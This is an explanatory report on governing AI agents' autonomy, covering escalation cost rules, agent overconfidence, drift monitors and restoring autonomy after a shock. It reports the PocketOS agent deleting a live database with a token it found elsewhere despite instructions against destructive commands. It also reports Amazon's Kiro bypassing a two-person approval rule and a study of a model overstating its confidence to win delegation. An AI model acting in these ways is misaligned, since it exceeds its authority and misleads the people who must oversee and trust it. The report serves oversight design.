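Airline pricing seems to have had more trouble. Sam Chamberlain, chief product officer at the pricing software company FLYR, told PhocusWire that the effect on AI-driven pricing models was "quite a mess". Chamberlain said newer models could adapt but most airlines still used older systems. FLYR sells the newer kind, and the comment included no error rates.

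These accounts concern forecasts, prices and loan losses. They do not show how an agent with authority to act would have handled the tariffs or the war.

### Nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

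The agent came across a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It did this with an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. A single request deleted the live database and made its backups unavailable, which Crane says took nine seconds.

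The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings made since that backup from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane blames Railway for tokens with unlimited powers. Abdelwahab, who works there, replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that the central weakness was that a program's request to delete a volume took effect immediately, while someone who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

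Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because, as Syed and colleagues note, a language model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the action.

The incident involved no regime change, so we can learn little from it about how agents cope with one. But it does show that an agent may respond to an unexpected obstacle by searching for another password and using it. A 2020 model with a missing input might have returned an error or a bad score, but it could not have done that. None of the monitors from 2020 could have helped either. Michigan's nurses had weeks to notice that the sepsis alerts were multiplying, whereas nobody at PocketOS could have stepped in within nine seconds. A delay before deletion protects the data even if nobody is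 watching.

### How much autonomy agents have in practice

There are few figures on how much autonomy companies give their agents, but records of failures offer some clues. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified 695 incidents in two public databases in which an agent's interaction with people had gone wrong. It classed autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or observed.

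All 12 types of failure in the study occurred at both levels of autonomy. At high autonomy, the incidents included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. The researchers add that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on its setup. They also observe that users often have to choose between approving every step and letting the agent finish the job alone.

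The databases contain only reported failures, so they cannot show what share of agents run with high autonomy or whether those agents fail more often. When the researchers checked a sample of records that their search had passed over, 8.2% met their criteria, which suggests that they missed about 230 incidents. Many reports also do not mention whether the agent needed approval.

An agent can have more autonomy than its owner intended. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. At PocketOS, the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the token allowed them anyway.

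The shop with the baking aisle could make the same mistake. Its manager might tell the agent to get approval for any order above 60 bags, even though the agent can log in to a supplier's website that accepts orders of any size. Then only the agent's compliance would prevent an order for 6,000 bags.

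## When an agent should escalate a single decision

A business that lets an agent place some orders alone but wants a manager to approve others needs a rule for which orders to escalate. The standard rule is to escalate when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of a review. This works only if the estimate of the agent's error rate is about right, and experiments from 2026 show that agents' own estimates are often far too optimistic. Agents have also been poor at noticing when they lack information, although the best models improved a great deal on one test of this during 2026.

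### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Suppose a wrong action costs c_w, a human review costs c_l, and the reviewer always makes the right decision. If the agent's probability of error is e, acting alone has an expected cost of e × c_w. A review costs c_l whether or not the agent was right. Asking is therefore cheaper when

e × c_w > c_l, or e > c_l / c_w

If a review costs $5 of a manager's time and a wrong order costs $200, an agent should ask for review when its chance of error is above 5/200, or 2.5%. An agent with a 1% chance of error should act alone, because its expected loss is only $2. At 10% the expected loss is $20, so it should ask.

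*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule in terms of the agent's probability of being right, which must be at least 1 − c_l/c_w, or 97.5% here, for the agent to act. It proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimates are accurate.

An agent may need different cut-offs for different mistakes. Suppose an empty flour shelf costs the shop $80, an unneeded case costs $20, and asking costs $5. If the agent plans not to order, it should ask when its chance of error is above 6.25%. If it plans to order, it should ask only when that chance is above 25%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, also distinguishes missed events from false alarms.

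### When reviewers err or answer late

If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, asking costs c_l + h × c_w, and the cut-off becomes

e > c_l / c_w + h

With h at 2%, the cut-off in the example rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. If the reviewer errs as often as the agent, even a free review is not worth having. The environmental study tested this. Its formula predicted that reviews would improve accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than 93.05% of the time, which was the model's accuracy on the cases it escalated. The measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

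If a late answer also costs $3 in lost sales, the cut-off rises again, to 8/200 + 2%, or 6%.

Waiting times can grow abruptly. Suppose a manager can review 12 orders an hour on average, and requests arrive at random. In a standard queueing model, the average wait is 25 minutes if 10 requests arrive an hour and 55 minutes if 11 do. At 12 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone can still reverse the action. If a supplier accepts cancellations for 30 minutes, the agent could place an order and ask the manager to check it afterwards. At ten requests an hour, the average wait is under 30 minutes, but about 31% of requests would wait longer than that. The framework suggests adding reviewers, escalating fewer cases or blocking that type of action. When no reviewer can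 answer in time, the system has to treat the action as refused.

A business needs to choose an agent's default separately for each type of action. Refusal is a safe default for deleting a database, but refusing a flour order during a rush leaves the shelf empty.

A crisis like that of 2020 can overload reviewers, and overload can also make their reviews worse. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer's time becomes more valuable as work piles up, so the best policy leaves more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes perfect reviewers but suggests that future models include fatigue, which could make people less accurate as their backlog grows. If the manager's error rate rose from 2% to 8%, the cut-off excluding waiting costs would rise from 4.5% to 10.5%.

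### Stated confidence after a regime change

The weakest part of the rule is e, the probability that the agent is wrong, because nobody can observe it directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the agent. Suppose the agent gives an estimate of 1% for each of 1,000 orders, and that this is accurate at first.

| | Stated error | True error | Wrong orders | Cost if the agent acts alone | Cost of reviewing every order |
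|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the regime change | 1% | 1% | 10 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| After it | 1% | 20% | 200 | $40,000 | $5,000 |

In both rows the stated error is below the 2.5% cut-off, so the agent asks about none of the orders. Compared with reviewing every order, this saves $3,000 before the change and costs $35,000 more afterwards. This is the main weakness of triggers based on an agent's own confidence.

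DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in an agent's error estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold. If an agent with a 2.5% threshold understates its error by 19 percentage points, its effective threshold is 21.5%, so it does not ask even when its true error is 20%.

The business can do better by including its own estimate of the probability, q, that conditions have changed. The chance of error is then 1% × (1 − q) + 20% × q, which exceeds 2.5% once q is above about 8%. News that makes a change 10% likely would therefore justify reviewing these orders, whatever confidence the agent states.

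Experiments with other kinds of model show the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much the accuracy of satellite-image models improved when researchers set aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence. As the researchers degraded the images more severely, the improvement fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, setting those cases aside lowered accuracy. The models were making confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold cannot catch.

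Confidence built up while conditions are stable can slow an agent's adaptation when they change. In a simulation in *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), one agent concentrated on the questions it was least certain about, while another chose questions at random. The first made smaller errors than the second while conditions were stable, but larger ones immediately after an abrupt change, because it first had to unlearn strongly held beliefs. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that some language model agents committed too early to a theory of how their environment worked and did not adjust when the environment changed.

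Agents can be badly overconfident even when conditions have not changed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks and then estimated whether the finished work was correct.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
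| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates improved when the researchers told the models to look for bugs first. The share of failed attempts that the models gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a model doing an ordinary review gave a small fix an 85% chance. A model looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered confidence about equally for good and bad work, so it did not help to tell them apart.

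Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that newer models are noticeably better calibrated, but their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from those they won't has stagnated and, on some benchmarks, worsened. Escalating the right decisions requires both. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which tasks to review.

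Recalibration can correct some of the error. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but consistently too high, and advises recalibrating it before treating it as a probability. But recalibration relies on past outcomes, so a regime change can make the correction out of date too. Overconfidence may also grow as tasks get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

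More elaborate methods also depend on well-calibrated estimates. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model updates its estimate of success as it works and calls in a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. In simulations, the method failed when those estimates were poorly calibrated.

An agent may also have an incentive to overstate its confidence. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language model its true chance of success on a task. The model then chose what to report to a user who was deciding whether to delegate the task for a fee. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its chance of success was low.

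### Triggers that do not use the agent's confidence

Businesses can add triggers that work even when the agent is confidently wrong. The clearest trigger is an irreversible action. If deleting a live database would cost $1 million, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in 200,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less often than that, a company would need about 600,000 consecutive correct decisions, so requiring approval for every deletion is more practical.

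A spending limit is the cost rule with a fixed error rate. If the company assumes that 1% of orders go wrong and that a wrong order wastes its whole value, a $5 review pays for itself on orders above $500. If it assumes 5% to be safe, the limit falls to $100. The limit caps the loss on any one order but not the total. With a limit of $500, the agent in the example could have made all 200 of its $200 mistakes without triggering a review.

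Payments are a sensible place for such limits, because Princeton University found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in its tests. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording joint work, describe how limits might apply to a refund. An agent proposes a credit above a policy limit, which sends the case to a human reviewer. The reviewer changes the amount, and another person must approve the new figure because it exceeds a second limit.

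An agent should also hand over a task it isn't authorized to do, however sure it is of the answer. It may be 99% certain that a customer deserves compensation and still have no authority to promise it. The protocol records a decision to abstain separately from silence, a timeout or low confidence, so a manager can see whether the agent needs wider authority or better information.

These triggers are reliable only if software outside the agent enforces them, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

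### How cautious models are by default

If a company sets no cut-off, it gets the model's default level of caution. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured that level in eight models, using tasks with recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check.

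Each case included a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass its prediction to a person half of the time. The last column uses the cost rule to show how much a mistake would have to cost to justify that level of caution, if a review costs $5.

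| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half of the time | Cost of a mistake that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

For orders where a mistake costs $200, the right level is 97.5%. The first six models would act alone too readily, while the last two would tend to ask even when the hint was certain to be right. The test gave the models no information about costs, so none of these levels is wrong in itself. But a company could not have guessed the levels from a model's size or maker. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI, differ by 38 percentage points.

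The researchers then removed the hints and compared each model's estimate of its own accuracy with its actual accuracy. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

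To correct the models' behaviour, the researchers told them that a mistake was four times as bad as a review, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% confident of being right. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and asking for a review.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
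| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training was more effective than instructions. Qwen3.5-9B learned from worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of a review. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

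Without the hint about its accuracy, the model's score fell to about 84%. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, which is where the exact figure mattered most, the model was right only 48–68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own reliability. This training would be little help if conditions changed, because a hint of 91% calculated from loans made before the change would lead the model to the wrong choice even though its arithmetic was correct.

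The tasks were also simpler than most work that companies give to agents, with two possible answers and known, fixed costs.

### Noticing that information is missing

Sometimes an agent needs to ask a person because the instructions leave out a fact. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice. It took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could mostly solve and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", but the instructions didn't define how quick. Agents could discover many of the gaps only after starting work.

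The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by another language model. If a question targeted one of the gaps, the colleague supplied the missing detail. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant.

The four leading models in the test solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details at the start, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

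The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and the agent finds each independently at that rate, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks. The model actually solved 39%.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked no more than 1.5 questions per task on average, although the average task had 3.8 gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a problem and did nothing about it. In eight of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong objective or invented information, it submitted its answer instead of asking, despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

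The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking a question raises the expected reward only if the question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap.

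*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by combining the share of its questions that are relevant with the share of gaps it finds, so an agent that asks about everything scores poorly. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, scores only 14.5%. In the paper's experiments, training raised a model's score by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and the model also solved more tasks. Training on one type of task improved its questions on the other, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask.

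Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80% on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%, Grok 4.7 scored 76% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. These scores are not strictly comparable with those in the April paper, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. But even on the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models must have become much better at asking, because the tasks are almost impossible to solve without it.

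Real people are less helpful than the simulated colleague. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, studied 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with 19 participants. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Zhou then tested four leading models in a more realistic simulation. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks when information was missing, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts.

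The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, but also 32–41% of similar facts that made no difference. So they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to ask about.

Neither benchmark tests a regime change. A careful reader can notice that a request for "quick pit stops" doesn't define the term, but a loan reported as "current" in 2020 had nothing visibly missing, so an agent that is good at finding gaps might still have accepted it.

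### Searching again or asking

An agent that notices it is missing information can often look for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) calculates when the agent should stop looking and ask a person, given that the person's attention is limited. In the paper's running example, an agent has to buy something but does not know the longest acceptable delivery time. Records of earlier orders may contain the answer, and the manager certainly knows it.

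Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance starts at 30%. It falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, 4% after four and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the records do not contain the answer.

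For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches. The first determines when to ask. The second determines when to stop searching while the question waits for an answer. Suppose each period of delay costs 1, the manager's time to answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available in half of all periods. A successful search then saves the answer and an average wait of two periods, worth 3 in total. Another search is worthwhile while

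q(k) × 3 > 0.1

or while its chance of success is above 3.3%. A waiting agent should therefore give up after five failures. When it should ask in the first place depends on how much it costs to interrupt the manager.

| Cost of interrupting the manager | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If an interruption does little harm, the agent asks at once, keeps searching while it waits and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. If an interruption does a lot of harm, the agent searches six times before asking and then waits without searching further.

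An agent with other work may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. An agent may also ask earlier if it can withdraw the question. In one of the paper's examples, this option lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though it raised the chance that the manager had to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

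When several agents share a manager, answering one question also delays answers to the others. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that accounts for this delay. In simulations with three or four tasks, it cost 18–31% less on average than simple rules such as always asking. They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers. When searches were expensive and the manager was rarely available, it cost 11% less than a policy that ignored the delays, though the result varied widely over ten trials. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, the two policies cost the same.

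In the model, a successful search always returns the right answer, but the researchers acknowledge that real records can be out of date, and many may be after a regime change. If one in five delivery times on file is out of date and a wrong order costs $200, relying on the records costs an expected $40 per order, compared with $5 for asking the manager.

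## When the whole environment has changed

An agent that is confidently wrong does not ask for help. But a company that runs many agents can look at their decisions together and notice a change that no single decision reveals. A group-level trigger detects such a change and reduces the autonomy of all the affected agents at once. Researchers have tested parts of such a trigger on simulated agents, but much of the design is still inferred from the failures of 2020. Staffing is the hardest part to plan, because if a shock raised the share of decisions that agents escalate from 2% to 30%, reviewers could face ten times as many cases as they can handle.

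Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 50 decisions a day and normally escalate 2% of them. Each agent escalates once a day on average. If one agent's rate doubles, its manager may see two escalations in a day, but an agent has at least two on about a quarter of ordinary days. If every agent's rate doubles, the total rises from 1,000 a day to 2,000, while chance alone would typically move it by only about 31. That figure assumes that the agents escalate independently. Agents that share a language model do not, so the company should measure how much the total varies from day to day.

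| Step | Counterpart in 2020 | Evidence for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Collect signals | Nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts | Simulations, for some signals |
| Apply an alarm rule | Exception reports at Hanesbrands | Simulations |
| Let someone act on the alarm | The University of Michigan's decision to pause the alerts | Inference |
| Switch to a reduced mode | JPMorgan Chase's stricter lending limits | Tests of software components, without live agents |
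| Restore autonomy | American Express's release to 10% of cardholders | One simulated model; the rest is inference |

### Signals and the alarm rule

A company can watch its agents for the kinds of warning that were available in 2020, such as missing groceries at Instacart, unusual bookings at the airline, nurses' complaints in Michigan and the announcement of the French lockdown. It can also track the override rate, the share of agents' decisions that people change. This rate often changes before outcomes are known, but it also depends on the people doing the overriding. Buyers at the online grocer often overrode their software in 2020 and got worse results, so a rise in overrides is only a reason to investigate.

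*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, adds signals that the models of 2020 did not have, such as changes in an agent's stored memory and in the versions of its tools. For teams of agents, it also lists lost messages, conflicting instructions and handovers that take too long. It remains an open question which monitors can detect such changes early enough to contain the damage.

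The number of escalations is an unreliable signal, because it may not rise when agents are confidently wrong. Reviewers can look for these errors by checking a random sample of the decisions that agents did not escalate. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,500 cases a day and normally receive 1,000. They could use the remaining capacity to check 500 randomly chosen decisions. If the agents' error rate rose from 1% to 20%, the reviewers would find about 100 errors a day instead of five. This works only for mistakes that a reviewer can recognise without waiting for the outcome.

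A simple alarm rule sets a limit several standard deviations above a signal's usual average. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) tested a limit of four standard deviations on 500 periods of synthetic financial decisions. The monitor tracked how the size of the decisions moved with costs. A monitor of average size would miss, for example, an agent that stopped buying less when costs rose but whose average purchase stayed the same. The researchers set the limit using the first 200 periods, counted false alarms over the next 100, and then changed the agent's behaviour, which the monitor detected.

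The same paper recommends basing triggers on the probabilities a language model computes before it writes its answer. These probabilities track accuracy better than the confidence the model states, but a regime change could make them wrong too.

In another simulation, reported in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour had drifted and none of the ten normal ones. The drifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the monitor's limit, so they were easy to spot. When the researchers set the limit by a different method, three normal agents also received a warning.

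Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms. If each of four signals gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks, independently of the others, there will be at least one false alarm in 19% of weeks, but two or more in only 1.4%. A company could add random checks when one signal appears and reduce its agents' autonomy when two do. A declared emergency could be enough by itself to reduce autonomy.

An alarm does not show whether the world has changed or the agents have. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which drift in the agents' behaviour, typically starting after 73 interactions, cut task success by 42%. Combining three remedies, including tidying the agents' memory and routing work away from drifting agents, reduced the drift by 81.5%. These remedies would do little for agents that are working as before in a market that has changed.

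### Who may reduce autonomy, and how far

If the error rate of the 1,000 agents rises from 1% to 20% and each wrong decision costs $200, the additional errors cost about $79,000 an hour. A manager who waits three hours for a director's approval therefore adds nearly $240,000 to the loss. It makes sense to let software or any shift manager reduce autonomy immediately, but to let only someone who has studied the evidence restore it. This is an inference from the costs, since the simulations of drift did not compare different rules for who may change the agents' autonomy.

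*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) proposes rules that let software restrict one narrow function without a person's approval. The function lets an agent start its step early by guessing what the previous agent will produce. If the estimated success rate over the last 100 trials falls more than 20% below the rate over the previous 500, the software switches the function to a more cautious setting for an hour. If too many bad guesses get through, it turns the function off for that pair of steps and calls the engineer on duty. If costs exceed a monthly limit, it switches every pair to the most cautious setting until the next billing cycle.

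A reduced mode can restrict agents without stopping them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes six ways to interrupt an agent: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. During a rush on flour, the shop's software could narrow the agent's powers to dealing with its regular suppliers, modify an order from 500 bags to 60, and defer a price change until Monday. It could also escalate a new contract to the manager, pause emails to customers, and roll back an order that the supplier had not yet shipped. Tallam timed a basic version of the software that makes such decisions at a few millionths of a second per decision, but did not test it with live agents.

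### When reviewers cannot keep up

After a shock that raises the escalation rate to 30%, the 1,000 agents send 15,000 cases a day to staff who can review 1,500. The backlog grows by 13,500 a day and reaches 67,500 after five days. Even if escalations then return to normal, the staff can review only 500 extra cases a day, so they need 135 days to clear the backlog.

If staff take cases in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the first day waits nine days. In their study of agents that share one person's attention, Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task separately is always optimal, because every answer delays the others. But when all answers take equally long, searching cannot help and the agents have no other work, the best order runs from the task that costs most to delay to the one that costs least. Suppose three cases cost $10, $3 and $1 for each hour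 they wait, and each answer takes an hour. The delays cost $19 in that order and $37 in reverse.

A better order protects urgent cases but does not shorten the queue. The table applies four remedies one after another, with invented figures.

| Remedy | Reviews needed per day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | The backlog grows by 13,500 a day |
| Sort 12,000 cases into 40 groups by cause, and check 20 cases from each | 3,800 | One wrong judgement affects 300 cases |
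| Let agents make 1,400 purchases alone, up to $100 each | 2,400 | Losses of up to $28,000 a day if 20% go wrong |
| Put off 500 cases that can wait a week | 1,900 | The cases return a week later |
| Apply a safe default to 400 cases | 1,500 | Some necessary actions do not happen |

Grouping saves the most time because a shock gives many cases the same cause. If a supplier has closed, staff can decide once what every affected agent should do. But a wrong decision then affects every case in the group. With a 2% chance of misjudging each group, there is a 55% chance of getting at least one of the 40 wrong. Checking 20 random cases from a group helps catch cases that only look alike. If 15% of the group have a different cause, the sample will include at least one of them 96% of the time.

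If agents must escalate every order above a spending limit, lowering the limit sends more orders to reviewers. A lower limit reduces reviews only if an agent may instead place a smaller order without review. At $5 per review, checking the 1,400 purchases would cost $7,000, much less than the possible loss of $28,000, so the company would review them if it had the staff.

Delay suits actions that can wait with little loss, or that the company can schedule now and still cancel. It gives the company time to find out what has happened. After a week, however, the first 500 postponed cases come due along with the new ones, and the company has to apply the default to 900 cases a day instead of 400. The plan also uses all 1,500 reviews, leaving none for random checks. To keep 200 checks a day, the company would need to apply the default to another 200 cases.

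Another response is to make agents escalate less. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. That is reasonable on a busy evening, but after a regime change it would return decisions to the agents just when they had become less reliable.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping agents completely can cost more than letting them act, even when they are unreliable. If agents are wrong 20% of the time and a mistake costs $200, acting costs an average of $40 per decision. Stopping is cheaper only if a missed action costs less than $40. A shop that loses $80 whenever its flour shelf is empty may be better off with an unreliable agent than with no orders, at least during a rush.

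A fraud system cannot just stop, because the bank still has to approve or decline each payment. In the earlier example, one million payments included 1,000 frauds of $100 each, and declining a genuine payment cost $10. Approving everything would cost $100,000, compared with about $220,000 for the model with too many false positives and almost $10 million for declining everything. Approving everything is the cheapest default, but only until criminals notice and exploit it. A bank could limit that risk by approving small payments automatically and still checking large ones.

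Stopping many agents at once can itself disrupt a market. If 1,000 shops each have an agent that orders a case of flour every three days, their wholesaler ships about 333 cases a day. If one trigger stops all the agents for three days, the wholesaler receives no orders, then perhaps 1,000 on the day they restart. Restarting the agents in batches would spread out the orders.

An agent may also be halfway through a task. If it has cancelled one supplier and not yet signed up another, pausing it leaves the shop without a supplier. So the reduced mode should let agents finish or undo what they have begun, unless that would be more dangerous than stopping.

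### Conditions for restoring autonomy

Before letting an agent act alone again, a company can run it in shadow mode, where it proposes actions but doesn't carry them out. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution* requires a new shadow run before software turns some disabled functions back on, and 24 hours in shadow mode whenever an agent gets a new model version. Many retailers did something similar in 2020 when they kept their automated forecasts running for comparison.

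If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $200, an agent should act alone when its error rate is below 2.5%. About 120 consecutive correct proposals would show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, provided they are a random sample from the new conditions. Reviewers could check 120 flour orders in a morning, but for loans they would have to wait until borrowers repaid or defaulted.

Shadow mode cannot show how other people would respond to the agent's actions. At Tmall Mart, for example, larger orders took longer to arrive, and a retailer would discover this only by placing larger orders. This is a reason to restore autonomy to a few agents first, as American Express did with its new fraud model.

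The conditions should not require the environment to return to its earlier state. In June 2020, Instacart's availability metric was still below its pre-pandemic level. If the company had suspended its model until the metric fully recovered, the suspension would have lasted well beyond the worst of the panic buying. A limit based on how much harm mistakes would cause avoids this problem.

Separate limits for reducing and restoring autonomy prevent constant switching between the two modes. A company might reduce autonomy when the error rate exceeds 4% and restore it after five days below 2.5%. It should also set a date to review the reduced mode, which could otherwise last for years, as some banks' overlays did.

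### A model of taking back control

One recent model treats taking control from an agent and giving it back as a single problem. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, start from the idea that an agent's mistakes cause further mistakes. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit then mislead it again. The researchers describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In simplified form,

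incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × remaining effect of past incidents

Suppose one incident a day occurs independently of earlier ones, and each incident directly causes 0.5 more on average. The long-run rate is then 1/(1 − 0.5), or two a day. If checks prevent half of the knock-on incidents, the rate falls to 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 a day.

Yan and colleagues analysed 163 recorded sessions of coding agents to test whether past incidents help predict later ones. They evaluated their predictions on 78 sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Incident history improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the data, by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), a modest gain of about 0.19 per incident. It also improved predictions in a second dataset of 950 task runs. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

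They then built a simulated project with two modes. In human mode, a person chooses the actions and how carefully to check the AI's suggestions, which can still cause incidents. In autonomous mode, the AI acts with only a small automatic safeguard. Progress and quality add to the score, while operation, checking, instability and each handover subtract from it. A learning algorithm receives the project's quality and the record of incidents, but not the true level of risk, and chooses how urgently to switch modes. The switch takes a random amount of time, so the model does not cover emergency stops.

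The table shows the average scores, where higher is better.

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate ideal, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy, with the timing of incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy, without the timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Human always in control | – | −96.0 |

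The learned policy closed 93% of the gap between permanent AI control and the ideal, and 75% of the gap for permanent human control. When a human was in control at the start, a policy given only the number of incidents, not their timing, did worse than never delegating.

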